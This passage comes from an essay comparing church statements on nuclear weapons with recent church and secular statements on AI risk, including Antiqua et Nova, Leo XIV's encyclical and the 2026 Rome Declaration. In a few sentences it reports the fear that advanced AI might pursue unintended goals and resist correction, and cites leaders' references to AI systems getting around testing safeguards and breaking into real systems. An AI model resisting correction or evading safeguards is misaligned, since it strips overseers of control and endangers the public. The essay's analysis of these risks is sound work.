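The second finding is the most secure because it rests on what the government said its weapons were for. The third depends on the stricter 1993 standard. Arsenals had shrunk considerably since 1986, and a defender of deterrence could have called that progress by the 1983 standard.

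The group was less careful with the history. They wrote that in 1983 the bishops had judged any use of nuclear weapons to be unjustified, but paragraph 150, which they cited, rules out only starting a nuclear war.

The 75 bishops spoke for themselves, not for the conference, and more than twenty of them had retired. But they included John Roach, the conference's president during most of the work on the 1983 letter, and Thomas Gumbleton, one of the letter's five drafters. Both had helped set the conditions that they now thought the government had broken.

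The Vatican came to a similar conclusion more slowly. The Holy See Mission to the United Nations says the Vatican pressed harder for abolition as the nuclear powers failed to keep their promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to disarm. In 2006 Benedict XVI called the idea that nuclear arms provide security "completely fallacious". A series of international conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna later examined what nuclear weapons would do to people. Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Nuclear Deterrence An Ethical Perspective* (2020) lists the Holy See among the states that launched this initiative.

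At the Vienna conference in December 2014, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, the Holy See's representative to the UN in Geneva, called the steps taken toward disarmament "limited, insufficient, and frozen in space and time" (*Statement by the Holy See at the Vienna Conference*, 2014). Clarke (2014), who covered the meeting for *America*, quotes Tomasi's explanation that the church had accepted deterrence during the Cold War to avoid something worse, but that the danger of accidents and terrorism was now too great. A Vatican official said the nuclear powers had not met the condition of disarmament, "at least fully". Clarke also reports that a Vatican official described political loyalty to deterrence as a religion in its own right, which is close to the Methodist charge of idolatry. The Holy See also issued a paper on nuclear weapons at the conference. Its key sentence, quoted in the IHM Sisters'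 *Catholic Morality and Nuclear Abolition* (2015), said it was time to affirm "the immorality of their possession" as well as of their use.

According to the Arms Control Association (2015), Tomasi also argued that deterrence had become less stabilizing in a world with several nuclear powers and gave other countries a reason to build their own weapons. Experts disagree about this forecast of how states would behave. His claim that the Vatican had consistently opposed the possession of nuclear weapons since John XXIII is harder to defend. John Paul II told the UN in 1982 that deterrence could still be morally acceptable, and a country cannot have a nuclear deterrent without possessing nuclear weapons.

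On 10 November 2017, at a Vatican conference on disarmament, Pope Francis became the first pope to personally condemn the possession of nuclear weapons (America, 2017; Davenport, 2017, *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons*). He said that the threat to use them, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned" (Pope Francis, 2017, *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*). In Hiroshima two years later, he called possession immoral.

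Francis first expressed concern about the catastrophic effects that any use of nuclear weapons would have on people and the environment. He then condemned their possession, citing the further risk of accidental detonation, and added that the weapons serve "a mentality of fear" and give a false sense of security. He did not say that governments had broken the conditions of the 1980s.

Francis's argument from the risk of accidents closely resembles one that the American bishops rejected in 1983 as too technical and hypothetical for them to judge. Francis accepted it, with some historical support from the Holy See's 2014 paper, which had described accidents, malfunctions and close calls. But the bishops' objection still has some force, because giving up deterrence also carries risks, and Francis did not compare them with the risks of keeping it.

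The nuclear powers failed to meet the condition of progress toward disarmament, as Pax Christi's bishops said in 1998 and the Holy See's diplomats said in 2014. The bishops thought that the other two conditions had also not been met. If the only problem were a broken condition, nuclear powers could regain the church's tolerance by disarming in earnest. But Francis's reasons include the danger that a weapon might explode by mistake, which remains for as long as the weapon exists.

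Catholics can still argue about how far his condemnation binds them, because he gave it in a speech to a symposium, which is not a solemn form of teaching. He also did not explain what it required of a Catholic officer in a missile silo. The American bishops had offered some guidance on that question.

### The ban treaty and the positions of 2025 and 2026

In July 2017, at the United Nations, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use such weapons. The Holy See was among the first to sign and ratify the treaty, which came into force in January 2021. It is the legal instrument against possession that the World Council's delegates asked for in Vancouver in 1983.

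Francis said that most of the world's states had decided that nuclear weapons must count as an illegal means of warfare, and he gave part of the credit to churches, alongside governments, international organizations, academies and other groups. His claim about illegality went too far, since a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined this one.

The American bishops have also continued to work on more limited agreements. On 3 February 2026, two days before New START was due to expire, Archbishop Paul Coakley, the president of their conference, called on policymakers to negotiate and to keep to the treaty's limits. In effect he was asking two governments to limit weapons that a pope had said they should not have at all. The Methodist bishops were in the same position in 1986, when they condemned deterrence and also asked for a freeze. The two requests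 are consistent if limits are a step toward abolition, but a government can easily welcome the call for limits and ignore the call for abolition.

The goal of abolition has not changed. In August 2025 Timothy Broglio, Coakley's predecessor and the archbishop for the armed forces, issued a statement whose title calls for the elimination of nuclear weapons.

### From nuclear war to climate change

After 1983, American Catholic documents almost stopped connecting nuclear weapons with creation. In their 1988 review, the bishops discussed missile defence for 29 paragraphs without mentioning creation. In 1998, the Pax Christi bishops wrote about the victims of a war, people made ill by weapons production, and the poor, but not about the rest of the living world. The bishops wrote about a planetary ecological crisis in 1993, but in a passage on economic development rather than in their pages on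 nuclear disarmament. By then, pollution and poverty seemed a greater danger to the living world than missiles, and the bishops had shifted their concern accordingly.

The United Methodist bishops kept the language of creation and applied it more widely. In November 2009 they issued *God's Renewed Creation* as a successor to their 1986 letter, *In Defense of Creation*. They named three threats that they considered connected: poverty and disease, damage to the environment, and the spread of weapons and violence. Nuclear weapons, the whole subject of the earlier letter, were now only part of the third. The broader message suited 2009 better, because poverty was killing many people at the time and nuclear war was not. But the bishops lost the argument about holding creation hostage, which had explained why a weapon could be wrong even if it was never used. That argument applied to nuclear deterrence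 but not to climate change, which nobody threatens to cause in order to keep the peace.

The World Council of Churches moved in the other direction. In 2009 its central committee addressed nuclear weapons again and repeated the Vancouver clause, which treats humanity as the victim. In 2014 the committee said that destructive uses of the atom misuse God's creation, a stronger theological claim about creation than any the Council made about nuclear war in the 1980s. But the committee was writing three years after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and it applied the claim to reactors as well as bombs. A reactor can contaminate land, but its owners do not threaten anyone with it, and many people defend nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. Churches that reject nuclear weapons but accept nuclear power may find the statement hard to use.

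Concern for the environment brought creation back into the nuclear debate at the Vatican. In his message to the Vienna conference, reported in the Vatican Information Service's *The Pope at the Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), Francis described the consequences of nuclear weapons as "predictable and planetary" and ended with the hope that a ban would benefit "our common home". The next year he used that phrase for the earth in *Laudato si'*, his encyclical on the environment. At Hiroshima in 2019 he called the use of atomic energy for war a crime against human dignity and against "any possible future for our common home". The American bishops had named nearly the same pair in 1983, the human person and the created order, but had said only that nuclear weapons endangered them.

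He still did not say that such a war would wrong God as the maker or owner of the earth. A home matters partly because someone lives in it, so his phrase can mean that the earth has worth of its own, or only that people need it. An unbeliever can accept either meaning, which was useful at a diplomatic conference.

In September 2025 the American bishops' conference published a paper on the lasting effects of nuclear weapons on environmental health. It is the only item on that kind of subject in a list of statements and background papers that goes back to 1983. The titles on the list mostly refer to treaties, countries and anniversaries, and none includes the word "creation", though titles are poor evidence of a text's content.

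In the same month, the Holy See Mission (2025) connected weapons with the climate in another way when it renewed a proposal at the United Nations for a global fund. The fund would use a fraction of the world's military spending to fight hunger and poverty and to address climate change. In this argument, the arms race harms the earth by using up money that could help repair it. The Methodist bishops had made a similar complaint about food aid in an early draft of their 1986 letter. Such a complaint would hold even if the weapons were perfectly safe.

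## What churches have said about AI since 2023

By 2025, when the American bishops published their paper on nuclear weapons and environmental health, churches were also writing regularly about AI. In most of their statements they argue from human dignity, and only a few mention human extinction. Church leaders who borrow from the teaching on nuclear weapons mainly borrow its ideas about war. When they mention creation, they are usually explaining why people can invent things and why machines are not people's equals.

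### First statements, 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it.

A month later, the central committee of the World Council of Churches issued a statement on the unregulated development of AI. Relying on warnings from pioneers of the field, the committee asked governments to act quickly on regulation and accountability. The statement was mild by the Council's standards. In 1983 the Council's assembly had called even the production of nuclear weapons a crime, but nobody on the committee proposed saying the same of AI.

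The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in the same month. It asked political and industry leaders to develop, regulate and use AI in ways that uphold humanity as "the crowning achievement of God's creation". The Methodist bishops had also argued from creation in 1986, but they put human beings at the end of a list that began with air and water, while the Southern Baptists ranked people above everything else, including the machines people make.

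They also wanted to meet AI with "eschatological hope" and to avoid both uncritical acceptance and fear. Their ethics agency had explained that hope in a 2019 statement of principles, which affirmed that "nothing we create will be able to thwart His redemptive plan for creation". In 1948, the World Council's delegates had similarly cited providence as a reason not to despair. As with nuclear weapons, this belief does not settle whether AI puts people in danger.

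Pope Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to AI. He began by writing that people cooperate with God's will to perfect creation when they use technology to make the earth a worthy home for the human family. But he warned that some of the options now in human hands "may pose a risk to our survival and endanger our common home". The American bishops had also paired the human person with the created order in 1983. Francis, however, was writing about technical power in general, and he referred readers to a passage of *Laudato si'* that gives the atomic bomb as an example. He asked governments for a binding treaty on the development and use of AI.

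In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He asked its leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and told them, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

A month later, leaders of several world religions signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in Hiroshima, which the organizers chose because of the bomb. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had drawn up the text in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. It commits its signers to transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. These principles were written for a different kind of problem from the bomb, and a company could honour all of them while building something that endangered everyone.

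### Antiqua et Nova and human survival

In January 2025 the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note comparing artificial and human intelligence, with Pope Francis's approval. Commonweal observed that the press had focused on its call for regulation, although much of the note is about what a human being is.

The departments open the note with creation, writing that intelligence is part of being made in God's image and that people should use it to look after the earth, which Genesis tells them to "till" and "keep". A later passage applies this idea of stewardship to the energy and water that AI consumes. The note therefore treats harm to the rest of creation as pollution that is already happening.

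The passage on human survival is in paragraph 101, in a section about war. It runs as follows:

1. It is a small step from machines that can kill precisely on their own to machines capable of destruction on a large scale.
2. Some AI researchers therefore fear an "existential risk", because the technology could act in ways that threaten whole regions or even humanity.
3. This danger deserves serious attention, and it continues an older concern about technologies that give war uncontrollable power over innocent civilians.
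4. The Second Vatican Council's call to consider war "with an entirely new attitude" is thus more urgent than ever.

This passage mentions both extinction and the possibility that AI itself would act in a threatening way, which is rare in a church document. It also draws twice on the church's nuclear teaching. The words about uncontrollable power come from Francis's 2020 encyclical *Fratelli tutti*, where he was writing about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as well as newer technology. The words about a new attitude come from section 80 of *Gaudium et Spes*, just before the council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of cities. The departments quoted the council's reason for rethinking war but not its condemnation.

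The first step is weak because a drone that picks its own targets is a long way from a machine that could threaten the human species. Researchers who worry about extinction mostly fear that a very capable system, whether or not it was built as a weapon, might pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist attempts to correct it. The Vatican could apply its teaching on war because it approached the danger through autonomous weapons, but it left out the version of AI risk that has nothing to do with war.

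In the next paragraph, the departments wrote that the theoretical risks of AI deserve attention, but that misuse by people with bad intentions is a more pressing concern, since AI, like any tool, extends human power. That was a reasonable judgment about priorities in early 2025. But by comparing AI to a tool, the departments assumed that advanced AI would stay under its user's control, which is the point that divides the experts.

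The note then asks for "a clear stand" against uses of technology that inherently threaten human life and dignity, and for the strictest ethical scrutiny of AI in weapons. It also repeats Francis's call to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The word "inherently" could matter a great deal, because the rule would forbid building an AI system too capable to control only if the system itself, and not just its misuse, threatens life. The note does not apply the rule to such systems.

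*Antiqua et Nova* uses its strongest theological language in a passage on religion. Some people hope that an AI more capable than human beings will give them the meaning and fulfilment that others look for in God. The document calls this idolatry, and adds that AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Bible because it can appear to speak. The Methodist bishops had also accused people of trusting something they had made, but they were writing about governments that relied on a nuclear deterrent for protection. The Vatican's charge concerns worship, so it does not apply to a company that builds dangerous AI for money and expects no salvation from it.

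### Magnifica Humanitas

Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, chose his name partly because of AI. According to The Pillar's guide to his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), he wanted to apply Catholic social teaching to a new industrial revolution, as Leo XIII had applied it to the first in *Rerum novarum* (1891). Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, and the Vatican published it ten days later. Its subtitle refers to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

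An encyclical is one of the most authoritative forms of Catholic teaching, and carries more weight than a note from two Vatican departments or the speech in which Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons. This one is addressed to everyone, not only to Catholics. The political scientist Maryann Cusimano Love describes it admiringly in the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026).

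Leo builds the text around two construction projects from the Bible. In Genesis 11, people try to raise a tower to heaven at Babel, and God scatters them. In the book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their ruined walls together, each household taking a section. Cusimano Love reports that Leo warns against a "Babel syndrome", an "idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak". Leo prefers Jerusalem's shared rebuilding, even if it is slower. He also insists that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it.

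The choice of Babel suggests that creation plays a smaller part here than it did in the American bishops' warning about nuclear weapons. The bishops went back to the start of Genesis because it tells how God made what those weapons can now threaten. In the Babel story, people presume too much and lose their common language, while the seas and forests are in no danger. The story suits a warning about a few companies that want to remake society, but it is less useful for a warning about a technology that might end society.

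The Methodists said in 1986 that national security had become an idol and that the poor suffered for it, while Leo now applies the charge of idolatry to profit, to which he says the weak are sacrificed. His charge fits the ordinary harms of AI, such as lost jobs and unfair decisions, better than it fits extinction, in which the strong would die too.

Cusimano Love also describes Leo as contesting the vision of people such as Elon Musk, who see humans as, in Musk's phrase, a "biological boot loader" for superintelligence. A boot loader is a small piece of code that starts a larger program and is no longer needed once that program is running, so this is the point in the accounts of the encyclical that comes closest to AI risk. The description is a little unfair to Musk, who shares the pope's worry on this point. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped people were not just the boot loader, but that it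 was unfortunately becoming more probable that they were.

### What Leo means by disarming AI

Leo presented the encyclical in person on 25 May, and the speakers included Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In his speech, Leo said that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed" and that he had deliberately chosen a strong word to get people's attention (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026).

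He took the word from nuclear disarmament. The church had long worked for disarmament, he explained, because it knew that every great technical power affects people's lives and so needs moral discernment and public control. "In a similar sense", AI must be freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He also compared AI with nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone.

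Leo's comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons and to nuclear energy have different implications. Disarming a country of nuclear weapons means dismantling them, and Francis had taught that nobody may even possess them. But Leo wants people to share nuclear energy. AI disarmed in his sense would still exist and serve better purposes, so his demand is closer to converting a weapons programme to power generation than to abolition.

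Giving AI good purposes is enough if the danger comes from what people want to do with it. But the reactor at Chernobyl had a peaceful purpose and still caused a disaster. If an advanced AI system could do enormous harm even when its owners meant well, it would need something more like a safety case than better intentions. Leo's call for "public control" could cover this, since a public authority could refuse to license an unsafe system, but he did not spell out what such control would involve.

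In the speech, Leo discussed loss of human control only in relation to weapons and did not mention human extinction. He said he had heard troubling accounts of autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". He also mentioned algorithms that use biased data to deny people health care, jobs or security, and the silence of those who have no voice in such decisions.

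Pope Leo urged vigilance by quoting Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, "Let us not sleep as others do." He left out Paul's warning in the verses just before it, that sudden destruction will come on people when they are saying there is peace and security.

Leo said little about creation in the speech. He spoke of hearing the cries "of the poor and the earth", and he listed caring for the common home among the things a human being can do. But his argument rests on the person, who has a freedom, an inner life and a calling to love and worship "that no machine can replace or block". The argument therefore would not apply to an AI that destroyed only fish and forests.

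Leo has invoked creation to encourage AI developers. In November 2025 he told a forum of them that technological innovation can be a form of "participation in the divine act of creation", and that their design choices therefore carry ethical and spiritual weight. The idea goes back to the mandate over the earth in *Gaudium et Spes*. It gives engineers a high calling and a responsibility, but no guidance on when to stop, which the Methodist bishops meant to provide when they described creation as under attack.

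The speech makes broad appeals but asks little of any particular group. Leo wanted designers and the people affected by their systems, and rich countries and poor ones, to build together. He asked believers to stay awake and keep building. He admitted that the church does not "possess technical answers" and does not want to displace the experts. The American bishops were equally modest about their expertise in 1983, but they still discussed specifics such as the 60 military targets in Moscow.

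### AI in war

The encyclical is most specific about war. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), the encyclical holds that people cannot delegate the decision to use lethal force, a position the Vatican has held for years. In paragraph 198 Leo writes that "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable", because AI does not remove the inhumanity of conflict.

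The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) explains this part of the text in its guide *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). The guide gives two causes for what Leo calls a "new arms race" in the passage beginning at paragraph 192. One is "relational poverty", a lack of real relationships among people and nations that makes force seem the natural way to settle a dispute. The other is that some economic and political interests oppose a culture of peace. The bishops conclude that moral judgment in war belongs only to human beings.

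The American bishops' tests in 1983 did not include this rule against delegation. Discrimination and proportionality depend on an attack's target and results, so in principle a machine that spared civilians more reliably than soldiers do could pass both tests. The rule would still forbid using it, on the ground that a person must answer for each death. Someone who cares most about the number of civilians killed may find that hard to accept, and the church needs to explain why having a human decide should matter more than the lives a machine might save. Antiqua et Nova partly explains this by saying that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgment. It also argues that easy, remote killing makes war more likely, a claim about consequences that could be checked.

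Global Sisters Report, an American Catholic news site, states in its summary of the encyclical that Leo calls just-war theory "outdated". Francis had moved in this direction in *Fratelli tutti*, writing that it was very difficult today to invoke the old criteria for a just war. If Leo has now given up those criteria, he has also weakened the most natural basis for extending the nuclear teaching to AI, because the American bishops based their 1983 rulings on the criteria, not on creation.

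But it is hard to see how a pope could do without those criteria entirely. A rule that humans must decide when to use lethal force implies that it is sometimes permissible, and they would still need a standard for deciding when. Leo may be objecting to governments that use the theory to justify wars they have already chosen, in which case the limits on how they fight would still apply.

### The Castel Gandolfo assembly

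The Vatican hosted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War from 14 to 16 July 2026. Pugwash, an association of scientists that has worked against nuclear weapons since 1957, helped organize it. More than 200 people took part. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates among them, including organizations that have won the prize. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) also lists former heads of government, nuclear policy experts, religious leaders, representatives of AI companies, and AI workers worried about how the technology is developing.

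The participants spent two days in the gardens of the papal summer residence at Castel Gandolfo. On 16 July, the anniversary of the first nuclear test, in 1945, they signed a declaration at Rome's city hall. The declaration calls for an "unarmed and disarming peace", a phrase from Leo's first words as pope.

The assembly was only partly a result of the encyclical, which gave an existing movement a new theme and a host. *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026), published on the opening day, attributed the assembly to the encyclical. But *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (IPPNW, 2026) names as initiators the IPPNW (an international federation of physicians against nuclear war) and a group of laureates who had held an assembly on nuclear war in Chicago the summer before.

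The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) opens by citing the nuclear age as an example of acting too late. It says the world had a chance to avoid living in permanent fear when scientists were first developing nuclear weapons. "We failed," it continues, and humanity has lived at the edge of nuclear annihilation ever since. The American bishops and the World Council of the 1980s wrote almost forty years after that chance had passed, so the signers were asking for early action that the churches had never been in a position to request.

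The assembly wanted rapid action to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Its main request on AI was narrower. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that participants called for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations. The declaration also covers autonomous weapons and the responsible development, use and governance of AI, according to Paoline's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*.

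Governments can interpret the word "reckless" to suit themselves, and none will admit that its own integration of AI is reckless. A treaty could more usefully name the functions that must stay under human control. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents had already agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement still allows AI to detect an attack, rank the targets and advise a president who has a few minutes to decide, and a mistake at any of these stages could start a war.

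Here the old church teaching applies without analogy, because a nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning would be the same war that the bishops condemned in the 1980s. In 1983 the American bishops had asked whether anyone could rule out computer errors in a limited nuclear exchange. An opponent of deterrence can add AI to the list of ways the weapons might go off by mistake, a risk that was one of Francis's reasons for condemning their possession. But this argument covers only AI as a cause of nuclear war, and leaves open what churches should think of an AI that could endanger humanity without nuclear weapons.

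The declaration is not a church document, and its opening appeals to humanity's "common future" rather than to God. It resembles the scientists' 1982 declaration in these respects and in where it was prepared. In 1982, however, the scientists spoke first and appealed to religious leaders to take up the issue, whereas in 2026 the pope had published his encyclical seven weeks before the scientists arrived. Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, said in Rome Reports' *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* that the laureates had given an example of Leo's "way of Nehemiah", in which people deal with a danger only by working together.

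### The churches that condemned nuclear war

None of the three bodies best known for condemning nuclear war in the 1980s has based its teaching about AI on its own earlier statement.

The American Catholic bishops have said the most. Several of their committee chairmen wrote to Congress in June 2025 with principles for AI policy, and their conference has since published a guide to AI and war. The guide starts from Leo's encyclical rather than *The Challenge of Peace*, which is understandable because an encyclical outranks a pastoral letter. But unlike a guide to an encyclical, the letter drew on long hearings and gave its statements different grades of authority.

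The World Council's central committee called for regulation of AI in 2023, but it did not apply the argument of its Vancouver assembly or the two Seoul affirmations about creation to AI. The United Methodist bishops do not seem to have written anything about AI on the scale of *In Defense of Creation*. That statement relied on creation more than the other churches' statements did, so no church has officially made the strongest version of the argument from creation in the debate about AI.

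Some of the clearest religious warnings about loss of control have come from individuals. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders who had advised Donald Trump, wrote him an open letter about AI. They wanted the United States to develop powerful AI tools quickly to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not to build autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

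Moore and Rodriguez did not speak for a denomination. Their distinction between tools and more autonomous AI is more useful to a legislator than Leo's call to disarm AI, because it separates what companies may build from what they may not. It is also hard to apply, because a company can make a tool more autonomous through small changes, and nobody can say exactly when it stops being a tool.

### Objections to the pope's position

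People who build and finance AI have sometimes thought the pope too alarmed, or at least too quick to moralize. When Leo posted his words about innovation and creation on social media in November 2025, the technology investor Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking picture, which he later deleted. Andreessen had made a more serious argument in a 2023 manifesto, where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" because AI could prevent many deaths from disease, accidents and other causes.

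In his speech, Leo praised scientists and engineers whose work might relieve immense suffering, and he told his audience not to fear AI. But Cusimano Love writes for the Arms Control Association that he is willing to have AI built more slowly if the result is better, so it is fair to put Andreessen's question to him. The answer depends on how likely a slower pace is to prevent a disaster, and how bad the disaster would be. A small chance of extinction could justify a long delay. Exclusion and domination, the harms Leo describes at most length, are serious, but it is less obvious that delay would cure them.

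Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, finds the encyclical too timid in another way. She argues in Global Sisters Report that its answer to what it means to be human in the age of AI amounts to one word, "remain", and that this is too small for the Christian tradition and for the present moment. Delio has long drawn on the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that evolution is still carrying humanity toward union with God. On such a view, God is still making human beings, and technology may be part of that process.

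She has a point about the tradition, because Christians hope for a new creation, not just the preservation of the old one. But humanity has to survive to become anything more, and her argument needs the limit that Leo's "remain" supplies. Without it, somebody could describe replacing human beings with machines as the next stage of God's work, much as readers of popular prophecy once described nuclear war as the fulfilment of God's plan.

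Those who worry most about extinction can make the opposite complaint, that Leo borrowed the most alarming comparison available and then applied it mostly to injustice. He would probably reply that injustice is already here and that the church has no special knowledge of extinction risk. The second point is weaker than it seems, because the bishops of the 1980s had no special knowledge of blast or radiation either. They relied on scientists the Vatican had convened for the purpose.

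Some people close to the Vatican have gone further than the pope. In October 2025 Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised Francis on AI, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A Catholic who agrees with him can cite paragraph 101 of the Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* on the danger, but the note supports a prohibition only through its general rule against technology that inherently threatens human life.

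## How far the nuclear statements serve as precedents for AI risk

The comparison between AI risk and nuclear war comes mostly from scientists, company executives and politicians, and church leaders adopted it later. The nuclear statements of the 1980s can guide churches on AI only to the extent that AI risk resembles nuclear war.

### The comparison and its critics

The best-known comparison of AI risk with nuclear war is the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a single 22-word sentence. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They were comparing how much attention the dangers deserve. They did not claim that the dangers work the same way or need the same remedy, so people who disagreed on those points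 could sign.

Later comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons were more specific. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applied the logic of deterrence to AI. It predicted that if one state came close to gaining overwhelming power from AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and it called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, found hope in the Cold War, when leaders avoided nuclear war because they understood that they too would lose. It called for governments to ban superintelligence for the same reason.

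By September 2026 heads of government were pressing for global controls on AI. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) likened this push to the early nuclear arms treaties. One candidate for UN secretary-general wanted governments to regulate AI much as they do nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

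Secretary-General António Guterres told a UN conference in July 2026 that people alive now may be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines live together, The Stack reported. The American bishops had called theirs the first generation since Genesis with the power to virtually destroy God's creation. Guterres's warning sets a deadline because it concerns control that people might lose, whereas the bishops were describing a power that people had gained and could still decline to use.

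The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they liken AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that such technologies change the world slowly because people and organizations need years to learn to use them, which leaves time to deal with the dangers. They also oppose copying nuclear weapons controls, because knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They argue that limiting AI to a few approved developers would be very hard and would concentrate power in those developers' hands.

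Their point about remedies is strong, because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium that few countries can produce, and AI has no ingredient quite so scarce. Their confidence that people can keep AI under control looks less justified than it did in 2025. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text of a statement in which leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission referred to recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real-world systems. These cases show that developers cannot always contain the systems they already have, though they do not show that AI could end humanity.

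A church that accepts some version of the comparison could borrow the doctrine that creation belongs to God and is not ours to gamble with. It could also borrow the Catholic bishops' method, which was to hold expert hearings, publish drafts and give different claims different levels of authority. Or it could borrow the form of their judgment on deterrence, which tolerated a dangerous practice on stated conditions. Someone who rejects the doctrine could still use the method or the form of the judgment.

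### Gambling with creation

People make nuclear weapons to destroy things or to threaten to, but they use AI to find drugs, translate letters and write software. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops did not oppose invention in its 1983 letter. In paragraph 319, the bishops quoted John Paul II's description of science and technology as "a wonderful product of a God-given human creativity" and his warning that their potential is not neutral. In the letter's last paragraph, they wrote that people must bring the power of the atom under "human control" and use it for everyone's good.

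The doctrine therefore cannot condemn AI as a whole, just as it did not condemn physics. It can condemn only systems that people cannot keep under control. The leaders' September statement comes close to the bishops' wording when it says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

Even for an AI system that could cause extinction, the principle "not ours to gamble with" is too simple. In the parable of the talents (Matthew 25), a master entrusts money to three servants. He praises the two who trade with it and punishes the one who buries it. So a steward may take risks, and sometimes should. But a steward may not stake the whole estate, because nothing would be left to recover with. This narrower rule applies to AI systems with a serious chance of causing extinction, but not to most of the industry.

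The charge that deterrence holds creation hostage does not apply to AI. A government with a nuclear deterrent threatens to do something terrible to get its way, whereas an AI developer threatens nobody and would gain nothing from a catastrophe. The problem of intending a wrong in order to prevent one, which greatly troubled the Catholic bishops, mostly disappears too. The remaining risk is unintended, which in just-war terms makes it a question of proportionality, so the case against AI depends more on estimates of risk and benefit. A plan to burn a city is wrong however unlikely anyone is to carry it out, but an unintended risk is wrong only if it is too large for the benefit, or if the people exposed to it had no say. The risk from AI would extend to nearly everyone, and few people have had a say in it.

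The standoff described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is an exception, because it involves a state making a threat. The bishops' tests of discrimination and proportionality apply well to it. Attacking a data centre far from any town would be much more discriminate than attacking sixty sites in Moscow. Proportionality is harder to satisfy, since an attack on a nuclear power's most valuable project might start the war everyone has been trying to avoid.

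### Unknown odds

The bishops knew a good deal about what nuclear weapons do, because doctors and physicists had studied blast, burns and radiation at Hiroshima and in hundreds of tests. By contrast, nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether the feared mechanism is real and how likely it is.

In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion did little to close the gap. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at only 0.074 per cent, so even the more sceptical group thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. These figures predate ChatGPT and are more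 useful as a measure of disagreement than as current odds.

But nobody knew the probability of a nuclear war in 1983 either, and the bishops still reached a firm judgment on first use. In paragraph 161 they wrote that crossing from conventional to nuclear war meant entering "a world where we have no experience of control", and they pointed to much testimony that control was impossible. They concluded that there was "no moral justification for submitting the human community to this risk".

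This is probably the most useful passage in the letter for anyone worried about AI, though it has nothing to do with Genesis. It requires no estimate of the odds, and it puts the burden of proof on those who say they can stay in control. Nobody has experience controlling a system more capable than its makers, and many experts say nobody knows how.

The argument fits AI less well for two reasons. The former officials and officers whom the bishops cited broadly agreed, while the testimony on AI is divided. AI also improves gradually, so developers gain some experience controlling it with each new model, whereas a government either fires a nuclear weapon or does not. The argument applies in full only if lessons from weaker systems stop working on stronger ones, and whether they do is one of the main points in dispute.

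### Human extinction and the rest of creation

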